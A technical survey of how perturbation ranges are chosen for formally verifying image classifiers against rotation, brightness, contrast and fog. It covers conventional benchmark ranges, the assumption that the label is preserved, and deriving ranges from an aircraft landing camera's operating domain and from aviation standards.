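# Choosing parameter ranges for semantic perturbation specifications, and when a transformation changes the true label

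## What a semantic perturbation specification says

Neural network verification aims to prove how a network behaves on every input in a set, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which score each label on a fixed list and return the label with the highest score. A typical goal is to prove that this label stays the same however someone alters a given picture within stated limits. Researchers have mostly set those limits pixel by pixel, allowing each pixel to become a little lighter or darker independently of the rest. A semantic perturbation specification instead sets limits on a change that a person would recognise and could measure, such as a turn of the camera or a dimmer lamp. It describes the change with a few numbers and gives a range for each.

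The meaning of a semantic perturbation specification depends heavily on its parameter range. A proof for rotations of up to 2 degrees is little help to someone whose camera tilts by 10 degrees, while a specification covering all rotations would require the network to classify a 6 as a 6 even when it is upside down and looks like a 9. Choosing the range requires different evidence from proving a property over it.

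### The property

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, set out a convenient notation. Let x be an image and T a transformation with parameter c, so that T(x; c) is the altered image. Let C be the set of parameter values that the specification allows, which is the perturbation range. For a network f and a label y, the property is:

for every c in C, f(T(x; c)) = y.

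For rotation, C might be the interval from -30 to +30 degrees. For two changes at once, C is a rectangle with one side for each parameter. The property concerns a single image x. Pei and colleagues call a network "locally safe" for x if it has the property at x, and "globally safe" if it has the property for all possible inputs, which is much harder to establish. In practice, people check the local property on a sample of test images and report the share that pass.

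Authors differ on what y is. Pei and colleagues use the network's own top k answers on the original image, which must include its top answer on each altered image. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses the true label, the answer that is correct whatever the network outputs. The two versions coincide when the network is right about x, but a network that calls a certain 3 an 8 at every angle passes only the first.

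The specification must hold for every parameter value in the range, so testing a sample of values does not prove it. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A network that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees may still be wrong in between. Pei and colleagues found that checking a finite list of angles is enough when pixel values are whole numbers, because many nearby angles then round to exactly the same image. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, at most 95,496 angles cover everything between -2 and +2 degrees. Most later work lets pixel values vary continuously, so there is no finite list to check.

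### Rotation, brightness and contrast

Rotation is a geometric transformation, meaning one that moves pixels. Put the origin at the centre of the image. To fill in the output pixel at position (i, j) after a rotation by θ, the program works backwards to the point in the original that lands there:

i′ = i cos θ + j sin θ

j′ = -i sin θ + j cos θ

This point usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four around it, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction s of the way from column k to column k+1, and a fraction t of the way from row l to row l+1, its value is

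(1-s)(1-t)·p(k, l) + s(1-t)·p(k+1, l) + (1-s)t·p(k, l+1) + st·p(k+1, l+1),

where p holds the original pixel values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Take the pixel ten places from the centre, at (10, 0), and rotate by 5 degrees. The formula leads back to the point (9.96, -0.87). Suppose this pixel sits on the edge of a white stroke, with row 0 black and row -1 white. The point is 87% of the way to the white row, so the pixel changes from 0 to 0.87.

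Some points fall outside the original frame, so the program needs a rule for filling them. That rule is part of T and can change the result. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verified a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) against sideways camera turns (yaw) of up to 2.5 degrees. They certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% when they repeated the border pixels.

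Brightness and contrast are photometric: they change pixel values in place. The formula is

x′ = clip(a·x + b),

where a is the contrast factor, b is the brightness shift, and clip replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Take a contrast change of ±10% and a brightness change of ±0.01, so that a runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from -0.01 to 0.01. A pixel with value 0.6 can go as low as 0.9 × 0.6 - 0.01 = 0.53 and as high as 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.67. Clipping plays no part here, though it would for a pixel at 0.95, which could otherwise reach 1.055.

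All pixels share the same a and b, so their values do not vary independently. A neighbouring pixel at 0.3 can range from 0.26 to 0.34, but when the first pixel is at 0.67, the neighbour must be at 0.34. Keeping only the two separate intervals would also allow a picture in which the first pixel has brightened to 0.67 while the second has dimmed to 0.26, which no setting of a and b can produce.

### Why a pixel-distance ball cannot replace the range

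A pixel-distance ball is the set of all images within some distance ε of x, where the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. It is a special case of the property above, with T(x; c) = x + c and one entry in c for every pixel. It is a reasonable model of sensor noise but a poor model of rotation.

The rotated pixel went from 0 to 0.87 under a turn of 5 degrees, so any ball around the original image that contains the rotated one has a radius of at least 0.87. But once the radius reaches 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform mid-grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. A specification built on such balls would require the network to classify that square as both a 3 and a 7, since it lies in the balls around images of both digits, and no classifier can do that.

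Sharp edges are the general reason that images that look alike can be far apart in pixel distance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that pixel values jump at the borders of objects, so a one-pixel shift that people barely notice produces a large pixel distance. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that images close in pixel distance do look alike, but the converse does not always hold.

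Robustness to small pixel changes does not ensure robustness to rotations and shifts. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to withstand small pixel changes. Its accuracy was 92.7% under a strong pixel-by-pixel attack, but 0.6% under a search over limited rotations and shifts.

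Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the substitution shrinks the range a verifier can prove safe. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they tested how far they could shift every hue around the colour wheel and still prove that the network would not switch to a randomly chosen wrong label. When they converted the hue range into a pixel-distance ball, the proof reached about 0.2 degrees on average. When they kept hue as the parameter and split its range into pieces, it reached about 58 degrees. A plain search first found errors at about 87 degrees, so the pixel-distance proof had missed most of the safe range.

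### What a verifier returns

A verifier usually cannot compute the exact set of rotated images, so it encloses that set in a larger, simpler one. Cohen and colleagues do this by bounding each pixel's value between two straight lines, one below it and one above it at every angle in the range. The verifier then passes this larger set through the network and computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of y minus the highest score of any other label.

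If the bound is positive, the verdict is "proved". If it is negative, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, call the case undecided, because the true margin may be positive and the enclosure too loose to show it. The remaining verdict is a counterexample, a c in C at which the network gives a different label.

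The field's annual competition uses the same verdicts. In 2026, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout, an error or "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong verdict (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Earlier editions tolerated counterexamples that lay slightly outside the stated input set. The 2026 rules do not, because with a tolerance one tool could prove the property over the stated set while another refuted it over a slightly larger one, and the judges would have to call both correct. For example, if a rotation range ends at 30 degrees, a misclassification at 30.001 degrees is not a counterexample.

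An enclosure can contain images that are not rotations of x, so a violating image inside it may not be a genuine counterexample. The results of Batten and colleagues seem to include such cases. They ran 50 digits through a small network under shearing, a sideways slant of the image. With looser bounds on the enclosure they reported 20% of images verified and 80% falsified, and with tighter bounds 26% and 74%. If both runs used the same 50 images, as the comparison implies, at least three went from falsified to verified, which could not happen if their counterexamples were genuine. To check a reported counterexample, the recipient can ask for its parameter value, apply T to x with that value and run the network on the result.

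Undecided cases are common. On a convolutional network, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and half an hour per image, the tighter method of Batten and colleagues proved the specification for 48% of images, refuted it for none, and left 52% undecided.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label over the whole range. An image that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure, so certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead discarded misclassified images first and reported 87.8% for digits rotated by up to 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues got the same result, 86 images out of 98, but reported it as 86% because they divided by all 100 images.

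Undecided images also count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's real performance, and more verification effort can raise it. Cohen and colleagues reached their 86% by splitting the 60-degree range into 6-degree pieces and proving each piece separately. With 1-degree pieces, the same network scored 98% over the same range, which was every image it classified correctly to begin with. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) explains that the range is split because the bounds over a wide interval can be too imprecise for any proof to succeed.

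### The hidden premise, and three tests of a range

The property takes y from the original image and applies it at every c in C, so it assumes that y remains the correct answer throughout C. Engstrom and colleagues build this assumption into their attack formula, which scores the network's answer on the transformed image against the correct label of the original. Rowe and colleagues state outright that limited rotations and shifts leave the label unchanged. This is often true, but a verifier cannot check it, because it works only with pixel values and scores, not with what the altered picture shows. Where the label has changed, a proof certifies that the network gives the wrong answer, and a counterexample may be an image the network classifies correctly. The self-comparison version needs the same assumption, because the network's answer should change when the correct one does.

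A range has to meet three requirements. The changes it covers have to occur when the system is used under the conditions it was built for, called the operational design domain (ODD). The correct answer has to stay the same across the whole range. It also has to be possible to compute the proof. Meeting one requirement is weak evidence that the range meets the others.

Certification can fail even when a transformation leaves the true label unchanged. Durand and colleagues examined a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is in view, and could certify 1% of test images under camera rotations of 1 degree and 16% under movements of 10 centimetres. Cameras on approaching aircraft surely move that much, and a runway in plain view stays in view when they do. For handwritten digits seen by a turning camera, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and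 zero at 10 degrees, although a person would have little trouble reading the digits at 10 degrees. Such low figures may reflect a fragile network or loose bounds, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

A proof can also cover changes that will not occur in use. For one classifier of German traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness to an average hue shift of about 139 degrees, again against a randomly chosen wrong label. A shift of 120 degrees turns red into green. Ordinary street lighting does not do that to a whole scene, and it is doubtful that the correct label would stay the same in a task where colour carries meaning. Upside-down digits can occur in use, since a scanner may well receive a page the wrong way up, but a 6 on that page would still look like a 9.

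Computability is the test that most easily dominates the choice of range, because its result is a number. Balunović and colleagues say they considered rotations of only 2 degrees either way for their largest networks because certifying such networks is challenging. That range is reasonable for testing a method, but it doesn't show how far a camera tilts. Limits set this way also become outdated quickly. On the digit task with 1-degree pieces, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds per image, while the 2019 tool took 211 seconds when they ran it.

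## Where the usual ranges came from

Most published ranges come from papers that introduce a new method and need some range to test it on. In 2017, Pei and colleagues tested rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, while Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30. Neither group measured how far a camera tilts or asked people which altered images they could still recognise.

Later authors mostly reused these numbers or chose others that their tools could handle. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certified rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) used one narrow range and one very wide one to test a way of reusing parts of one proof in the next. The table compares these ranges with those in the other main papers.

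| Paper | Changes and ranges | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, 2017 | Rotation ±2°, scaling 0.99 to 1.01, shift ±10 pixels, brightness ±100 out of 255, and others | None for the numbers; mirror images left out for driving as unrealistic |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2017 | Rotation ±30°, shift of about 10% | To keep the altered image visually similar |
| Balunović and colleagues, 2019 | Digits: rotation ±30° or shift ±2 pixels. Colour photographs: rotation ±10°, or ±2° for large networks | None for ±30° or ±10°; for ±2°, large networks are hard to certify |
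| Mohapatra and colleagues, 2019 | Hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast, rotation | No range fixed in advance; the method looks for the largest provable change |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet: rotation ±30° | A "predefined" range for the attacker; changes of this kind preserve meaning |
| Fischer and colleagues, 2021 | Digits: rotation ±2° with contrast ±10% and brightness ±1%; rotation ±40° | The first "inspired by" Balunović and colleagues; the second to get a large parameter space |
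| Batten and colleagues, 2024 | Digits: rotation ±30° | Same test as Balunović and colleagues |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Rotation ±30° for digits, ±10° and ±5° for photographs; scaling and shearing of 1 or 2%; shift ±1 pixel | Comparison with earlier tools |

Only one decision in the table depends on the system's intended use. Pei and colleagues left mirror images out of their tests of self-driving models because a mirrored road scene is not realistic, but kept them for ImageNet classifiers.

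### The origin of 30 degrees

Engstrom and colleagues were looking for adversarial examples, which are altered images that a classifier gets wrong even though a person finds them similar to the original. To preserve that similarity, they limited rotation to 30 degrees and shifts to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. They call these limits relatively small and give no other reason for choosing them. They also say that defining visual similarity precisely would be extraordinarily difficult because it would require a formal account of human perception.

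They used the same 30 degrees for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet, although a digit and a photograph of a dog may not tolerate the same rotation. The 10% is approximate, at 3 of 28 pixels (11%) for digits and 24 of 299 (8%) for ImageNet.

A loose limit does little harm in a search for errors, because anyone can look at the images that fooled the network and discard those that a person would also misread. Engstrom and colleagues print a sample of theirs. A proof over the same range requires the network to give the original label at every angle and shift, including combinations nobody has looked at. A limit that was adequate for the attack therefore needs a better justification in a specification.

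The 30-degree limit seems not to have come from data augmentation, the common practice of training networks on randomly altered copies of their images. Engstrom and colleagues describe the standard augmentation for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as random crops. They added random rotations of up to 30 degrees themselves to match the range of their attack, then tried a wider version with 40 degrees. Somebody may well have trained with 30 degrees before 2017, but Engstrom and colleagues cite no such precedent for their limit.

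In 2019 Balunović and colleagues certified digits over the same 30 degrees of rotation. They don't say where they got the angle, but it probably came from Engstrom and colleagues, whose work they cite for the random attack they ran before attempting proofs. But they let digits shift by 2 pixels instead of 3, and rotated small colour photographs by 10 degrees instead of 30.

Li and colleagues come closer to an argument about meaning when they remark that a picture of a car still contains a car after a turn of 10 degrees. That is surely right, but their ImageNet result covers turns three times as large, and the 1,000 categories include many objects other than cars.

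The most recent work used 30 degrees mainly because earlier work had. Batten and colleagues compared their proofs with the 2019 result on the same 98 digits. Cohen and colleagues, who eventually aim to verify runway detection during landing, say they adopted earlier evaluation protocols to make their results directly comparable. In that passage they specify only the choice of test images, but they also use the 2019 range for digits.

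### How computing cost sets the width

Pei and colleagues do not explain how they chose their ranges, but the amount of computation involved suggests a reason. Their tool, VeriVis, tries every distinct image that a change can produce. The next table gives their main ranges, the largest number of parameter values VeriVis has to try for a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the average time per image for VGG-19, the slowest of their ImageNet classifiers.

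| Change | Range | Values to try | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 3 directions | 3 | 1.1 |
| Blur by averaging | squares 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | ±100 out of 255 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Shift | ±10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 |
| Covering patch | any position | 33,856 | 238 |
| Rotation | ±2° | 95,496 | 715 |
| Scaling | factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,799 |
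| Shearing | ±0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 |

The three most expensive changes have by far the narrowest ranges. Brightness is cheap because it adds the same whole number to every pixel, so the count does not depend on the size of the picture. A shift of 100 out of 255 is drastic, yet VeriVis can cover everything up to it in five seconds. For rotation the count can grow with the square of the number of pixels. It rises from 95,496 for 224-pixel pictures to 225,552 for 299-pixel ones. (The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for the larger size, which seems to be a slip.)

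The visibility of a change does not explain the ranges. The shift can move the whole picture by 10 pixels, while scaling by 1% moves a point at the middle of an edge by only about one pixel. Yet the scaling range needs 600 times as many values and takes half an hour instead of nine seconds. If the number of distinct angles grows in proportion to the range, rotations of up to 30 degrees would have taken about three hours per picture.

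Geometric changes are awkward for other methods as well. Li and colleagues divide transformations by whether applying one twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. Two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift, but two rotations only approximately equal one larger rotation, because each blends neighbouring pixels and introduces a small error. Li and colleagues needed a separate, more elaborate method to bound that error.

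Balunović and colleagues used smaller ranges when they combined more changes. They rotated digits by up to 30 degrees when nothing else changed, by up to 5 degrees when scale, contrast and brightness changed too, and by up to 2 degrees when they added shearing. They rotated colour photographs by up to 10 degrees alone, 2 degrees with shearing, and 1 degree with scale, contrast and brightness. These smaller angles don't reflect how cameras behave, since a change in light doesn't make a camera tilt less. Even with the smaller angle, the 5-degree combination was harder to certify than the 30-degree rotation alone, and the certified share of digits fell from 87.8% to 34%.

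Larger networks also took longer to verify. At the 2 degrees that Balunović and colleagues chose for their large networks, the verifier averaged 528 seconds per image on a network of 312,000 neurons and 1,652 seconds on one of 558,000.

Current tools are far faster, on colour photographs as well as digits. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 65% of colour photographs in 1.9 seconds each, on a network that classifies 74% of unrotated images correctly. The 2019 tool also certified 65% but took 2,390 seconds per image when they ran it. They also certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 5 degrees in 3.7 seconds each, on a network they had not trained for geometric robustness.

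Faster proofs have not led to wider ranges. Cohen and colleagues still use 30 degrees for digits, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for TinyImageNet, so the angle falls as the images become harder to certify. Proofs now take a second or two per image, so computing time is a much weaker reason for a 10-degree limit than it was in 2019, though it may still be a fair reason for large photographs.

### How results move with the range

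Widening a range can only lower the share of images that pass, sometimes steeply, because every old requirement still applies. When Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range from ±2 to ±3 degrees for an open-source version of Nvidia's Dave self-driving model, the average number of violations per image rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. The model predicts a steering angle from a road image, and a violation is a rotation that changes the prediction by more than 0.1 from the one for the original image.

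Pei and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of values to check, but that can explain only part of it, because the range grew by half while the violations grew by a factor of 2.6. For this model's small input images, there are at most 8,370 distinct angles within ±2 degrees, so about 16% of them failed. If distinct angles are evenly spread, the extra degree on each side adds about 4,200 more, and roughly 53% of those failed. The model therefore did much worse on rotations between 2 and 3 degrees than on smaller ones. These figures are rough because the main results are averages over only ten images, and elsewhere the paper reports 1,207 violations for the same model at ±2 degrees.

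The parameter values that cause errors can be scattered across a range. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled their ImageNet classifiers and found correct answers between the wrong ones. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the brightness values that caused errors, although with blur, in the example they show, errors began at a certain strength and continued above it. Testing only the two ends of a proposed range is therefore a poor way to learn whether the network makes errors in between.

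Adding a second kind of change can matter more than widening the first. For an ordinary digit classifier, Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst rotation within 30 degrees cut accuracy from 99% to 71%, and the worst shift within 3 pixels cut it to 90%. Allowing both at once cut it to 26%, a loss of 73 percentage points, compared with 38 for the two separate losses combined. They searched only 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. Separate proofs for each range in a table like the first one above would not cover a camera that both tilts and moves.

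Fischer and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the scoring rule matters over a wide range. They rotated digits by up to 40 degrees in either direction and divided the range into 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees, because they wanted a large parameter space in which to share work between proofs. They proved 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the images, since an image counts only if all 200 of its pieces are proved. For the remaining images, the verifier must have proved about 79% of the pieces on average, or some 63 of the 80 degrees. It failed on a minority of angles for most images, but a reader who sees only the 15% figure might conclude that the network cannot handle rotation.

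With the same network and a range of ±2 degrees, plus small changes in contrast and brightness, they certified 95% of images. They had trained this network to withstand small altered patches, so its poor result at 40 degrees is unsurprising. Training can affect the result as much as the range does. When Balunović and colleagues certified digits against shifts of up to 2 pixels, an ordinarily trained network scored 12%. Training on shifted copies raised this to 46.5%, and also training against small pixel changes raised it to 77%. In their main comparison, they trained every network on the kind of change they later certified. A high score over a conventional range partly reflects this training and is weak evidence that the range was sensible.

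For each image, Mohapatra and colleagues look for the largest δ such that the network keeps its original label for every parameter value of size up to δ, so they don't have to choose a range. For three networks that classify digits, the provable δ for rotation averaged 47 to 49 degrees, and a plain search found the first errors at 49 to 55 degrees. These numbers describe the networks well, and they suggest that 30 degrees was well within what digit classifiers could handle. But a network that wrongly labeled an upside-down 6 as a 6 would get an even larger δ. An engineer can therefore compare δ with a required range, but has to get that range from somewhere else.

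### What a shared range is good for

The best argument for conventional ranges is that they let people compare tools on equal terms. Balunović and colleagues ran their tool and an older method, which bounds each pixel separately, on the same networks and images, and divided the ranges in the same way. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified 87.8% with the new tool and 7.1% with the old one. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, the figures were 77% and zero. If each method had been tested on a different range, nobody could have told how much of the gap was due to the method. An arbitrary range works for this purpose, as long as it isn't so easy that every tool succeeds or so hard that they all fail.

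The 30-degree digit test is close to failing that condition. In 2024, Batten and colleagues certified 91 of the 98 correctly classified digits, at about 28 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues certified all 98, so a new tool can improve only the speed of certification on this network.

A comparison can be unfair even when both verifiers use the same range. Cohen and colleagues tested their own tool and FGV, an earlier verifier built for speed, on colour photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees. On a network trained to suit FGV, both tools certified 63% of images. On a network without that training, FGV certified at most 23%, however finely they divided the range, while their own tool certified 65%.

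The kind of guarantee can differ too. Li and colleagues' ImageNet result, 30.4% at ±30 degrees, isn't directly comparable with the digit results because it applies to a "smoothed" classifier, which randomly alters its input and returns the most likely label across those alterations. Cohen and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison because they want deterministic guarantees. The ImageNet result was still notable in 2021, since Li and colleagues say they were the first to certify a nontrivial share of that dataset.

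None of this helps much in deciding whether a particular system is safe to use. Suppose a scanner tilts pages by up to 5 degrees. A proof over ±30 degrees covers that range, as long as the rotation formula and the border filling match what the scanner does and nothing else changes. A failure over ±30 degrees is uninformative, because the only error may be at 27 degrees, a tilt the scanner never produces.

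## Deriving a range from the task and its operating conditions

The scanner's 5 degrees has to come from somewhere, such as the width of its paper guides or measurements of a few hundred scanned pages. An engineer can get from operating conditions to an image parameter in five steps:

1. List the conditions in the system's operational design domain (ODD).
2. For each condition, find the physical quantity that varies, such as an aircraft's roll angle, the light level or the density of fog, and find its limits.
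3. Work out what the camera does with that quantity. The result is an image parameter, such as an angle or a contrast factor.
4. Widen the limits to allow for errors in mounting the camera and in measuring the quantity.
5. Remove combinations of values that cannot occur together.

Step 1 needs a rule for conditions that the list leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) describes two such rules from ASAM OpenODD, a format for writing down the conditions in which automated vehicles may operate. The restrictive rule excludes anything the list omits from the ODD, and the permissive rule includes it. A permissive list that omits fog therefore allows fog of any density, so the range has no upper limit. The restrictive rule suits verification better, because a proof covers only the changes specified in it.

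Step 3 is easy to get wrong even for a change as simple as dimming. Suppose a lamp over a conveyor belt can fade to 80% of its normal output. With a fixed exposure, the camera then receives 80% of the light at every pixel. But ordinary image files store roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, and 0.8 to that power is about 0.90. In the formula a·x + b, the lamp therefore gives contrast factors a between 0.90 and 1, with b at zero. Ignoring the encoding would extend the range down to 0.8, about twice the actual change. The range also depends on the camera's settings, because automatic exposure could cancel most of the dimming and leave a noisier picture.

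Fog does not reduce to a single contrast factor at all. The usual model, Koschmieder's law, gives each pixel the value

J·t + A·(1 - t), with t = exp(-βd),

where J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the fog's density. Weather reports give visibility V instead of density, and β is about 3.9/V. When visibility is 300 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 52% of its contrast and an object 100 metres away keeps 27%. To turn a visibility limit into a set of images, an engineer needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

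### A rotation range for a runway camera

Roll is a simpler case, with published limits. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released a collection of runway images for training landing systems and defined an aircraft's positions and angles on a typical approach. They allowed up to 10 degrees of roll (tilting the wings) and 10 degrees of yaw (pointing the nose away from the runway's direction) to either side. They say they based the definition on aeronautical standards, but they don't trace these limits to specific ones.

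*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) replaced these limits with three sets that depend on the distance to the threshold, the line where the landing runway begins.

| Distance before the threshold | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±30° | ±24° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±15° | ±24° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±10° | ±18.5° |

If the camera points exactly along the aircraft's roll axis, a 10-degree roll rotates the image 10 degrees about its centre in the opposite direction. The roll limits are then also the image rotation limits, so the specification for the last 2.5 kilometres starts from a rotation range of ±10 degrees.

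This correspondence fails if the camera points slightly downwards. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60 degrees. If the camera points 5 degrees below the roll axis, the image turns about a point 78 pixels above its centre, so a roll of 10 degrees also moves whatever was at the centre by about 13 pixels. A specification that only rotates images about their centres would leave these views out. It also needs a shift, or a full model of the camera.

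The range also depends on the aircraft's roll when the camera took the test picture. Near the runway, the ODD allows up to 10 degrees of roll each way, so the range for a level picture is ±10 degrees. For a picture taken at 8 degrees of right roll, the range is another 2 degrees to the right and 18 to the left. Applying ±10 degrees to that picture would require correct answers up to 18 degrees of right roll, which the ODD excludes, and would omit left rolls between 2 and 10 degrees, which it allows. Bougacha and colleagues drew the rolls in their images at random from within the allowed limits, so nearly every image needs its own range.

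Suppose, for illustration, that installers can align the camera to within 1 degree and that the instrument used to measure the roll limits is accurate to half a degree. With these tolerances, the range for a level picture becomes ±11.5 degrees. The errors add in full because the proof should still hold when both are at their largest.

LARD 2.0 also has a much wider margin. It labels a runway "Extended ODD" if some parameter exceeds its normal limit but stays within twice that limit, so rolls of up to 20 degrees near the runway can fall into this band. Bougacha and colleagues use the band mainly to avoid penalising a detector for finding runways just outside the ODD. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 in the band, and one trained on both groups found 7,808. Training beyond the limits therefore seems useful, but a specification that required correct answers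 at twice the limit would be far stricter than mounting errors justify.

Step 5 makes a large difference here. A single specification for the whole approach would have to use ±30 degrees throughout, so it would require correct answers at 30 degrees of roll a few hundred metres from the runway. On a plot of distance against roll, three specifications, one for each stretch of the approach, cover only 57% of the area that the single specification covers.

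The angles also affect one another. LARD 2.0 defines roll and pitch (tilting the nose up or down) relative to the aircraft's own axes, and yaw relative to the runway. An aircraft that rolls by 30 degrees and then pitches by 10 degrees about its tilted wing axis also turns its nose about 5 degrees sideways. Bougacha and colleagues added tolerance margins partly because this interaction could otherwise put a pose generated within the limits outside them.

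The camera's field of view also limits the range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses the same landing task, includes full runway visibility in its ODD. This may explain why the yaw limit falls to 18.5 degrees near the runway, although Bougacha and colleagues don't give a reason. At a distance of 280 metres, if the aircraft is 3 degrees to one side of the centreline, the far corner of a 45-metre-wide runway is nearly 8 degrees off to the side. Adding 24 degrees of yaw would put that corner almost 32 degrees from the centre of the picture, which extends only 30 degrees to each side. With 18.5 degrees of yaw, the corner stays in the picture. A camera with a narrower view would need a tighter yaw limit on the same flight.

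Rotating a picture also leaves empty corners that have to be filled, whereas a real camera that rolls captures new scenery there. The filled area is about 7% of a square picture at 10 degrees and about 15% at 30 degrees. Starting from a wider picture and cropping it after the rotation avoids the filling.

The roll limits have the weakest evidence in the derivation. Bougacha and colleagues describe their changes as tightening the approach, and they did reduce the allowed sideways position from 4 degrees to 3. But they also tripled the roll limit at long range and increased the yaw limit everywhere, without explaining either change. Their pitch range, from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up, is also odd for an aircraft, because airliners usually approach with the nose slightly up. It may describe a camera that points downwards. Anyone certifying a system would want to check these limits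 against recorded landings.

Even so, limits like these are much better evidence for a landing system's range than a range borrowed from handwritten digits. Cohen and colleagues tested only conventional ranges, but they too say that the set of inputs must accurately reflect the intended perturbations. They plan to extend their method to runway detection, where the correct answer is a box that moves with the runway. A justified range may also be far wider than current tools can certify. Durand and colleagues could certify almost no runway images at 1 degree of rotation, and the roll limit near the runway is ten times larger.

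### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation regulators leave the choice of ranges to the applicant. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the applicant to state the operating domain and provide evidence for it. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and lists robustness testing as part of that evidence. An applicant who declares rolls of up to 10 degrees therefore has a reason to test or verify up to 10 degrees, but must also justify that limit.

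The rules are still being developed. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning discusses operational design domains and includes a visual landing system among its examples, but EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. The first formal rule proposal dates from November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on it closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

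The aviation industry's standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aircraft equipment, are jointly preparing ED-324/ARP6983 on systems built with machine learning. In August 2025, the two organizations were aiming to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment that month. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It listed a target of June 2027 for the accompanying use cases, which are more likely to include worked examples of ranges.

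ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing a road vehicle's ODD. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that the standard treats the type and geometry of the road as main attributes, so a highway and a city street with tight corners count as different domains. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Both apply to many tasks and kinds of network, so they are unlikely to specify a particular angle or fog density.

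Bougacha and colleagues mention a process that gives more specific help with step 3. Cappi and colleagues developed it to translate the limits of a whole system into requirements on its images, and demonstrated it on the first LARD dataset. Their requirements concern training and test data, but setting a perturbation range requires the same translation.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

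When no rule or expert can give the limits, it may be possible to derive them from recordings of the system's surroundings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They note that the range of a single parameter is sometimes obvious, but that relations between parameters are much harder to write down in advance. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

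The method treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point, for example one with a certain distance, roll and yaw. It places a bell-shaped score around every point, equal to 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 further away. The bells are narrower where the recordings are sparse. For a new combination x, the method merges the individual scores α₁, α₂ and so on into

α(x) = 1 - (1 - α₁(x))·(1 - α₂(x))· …

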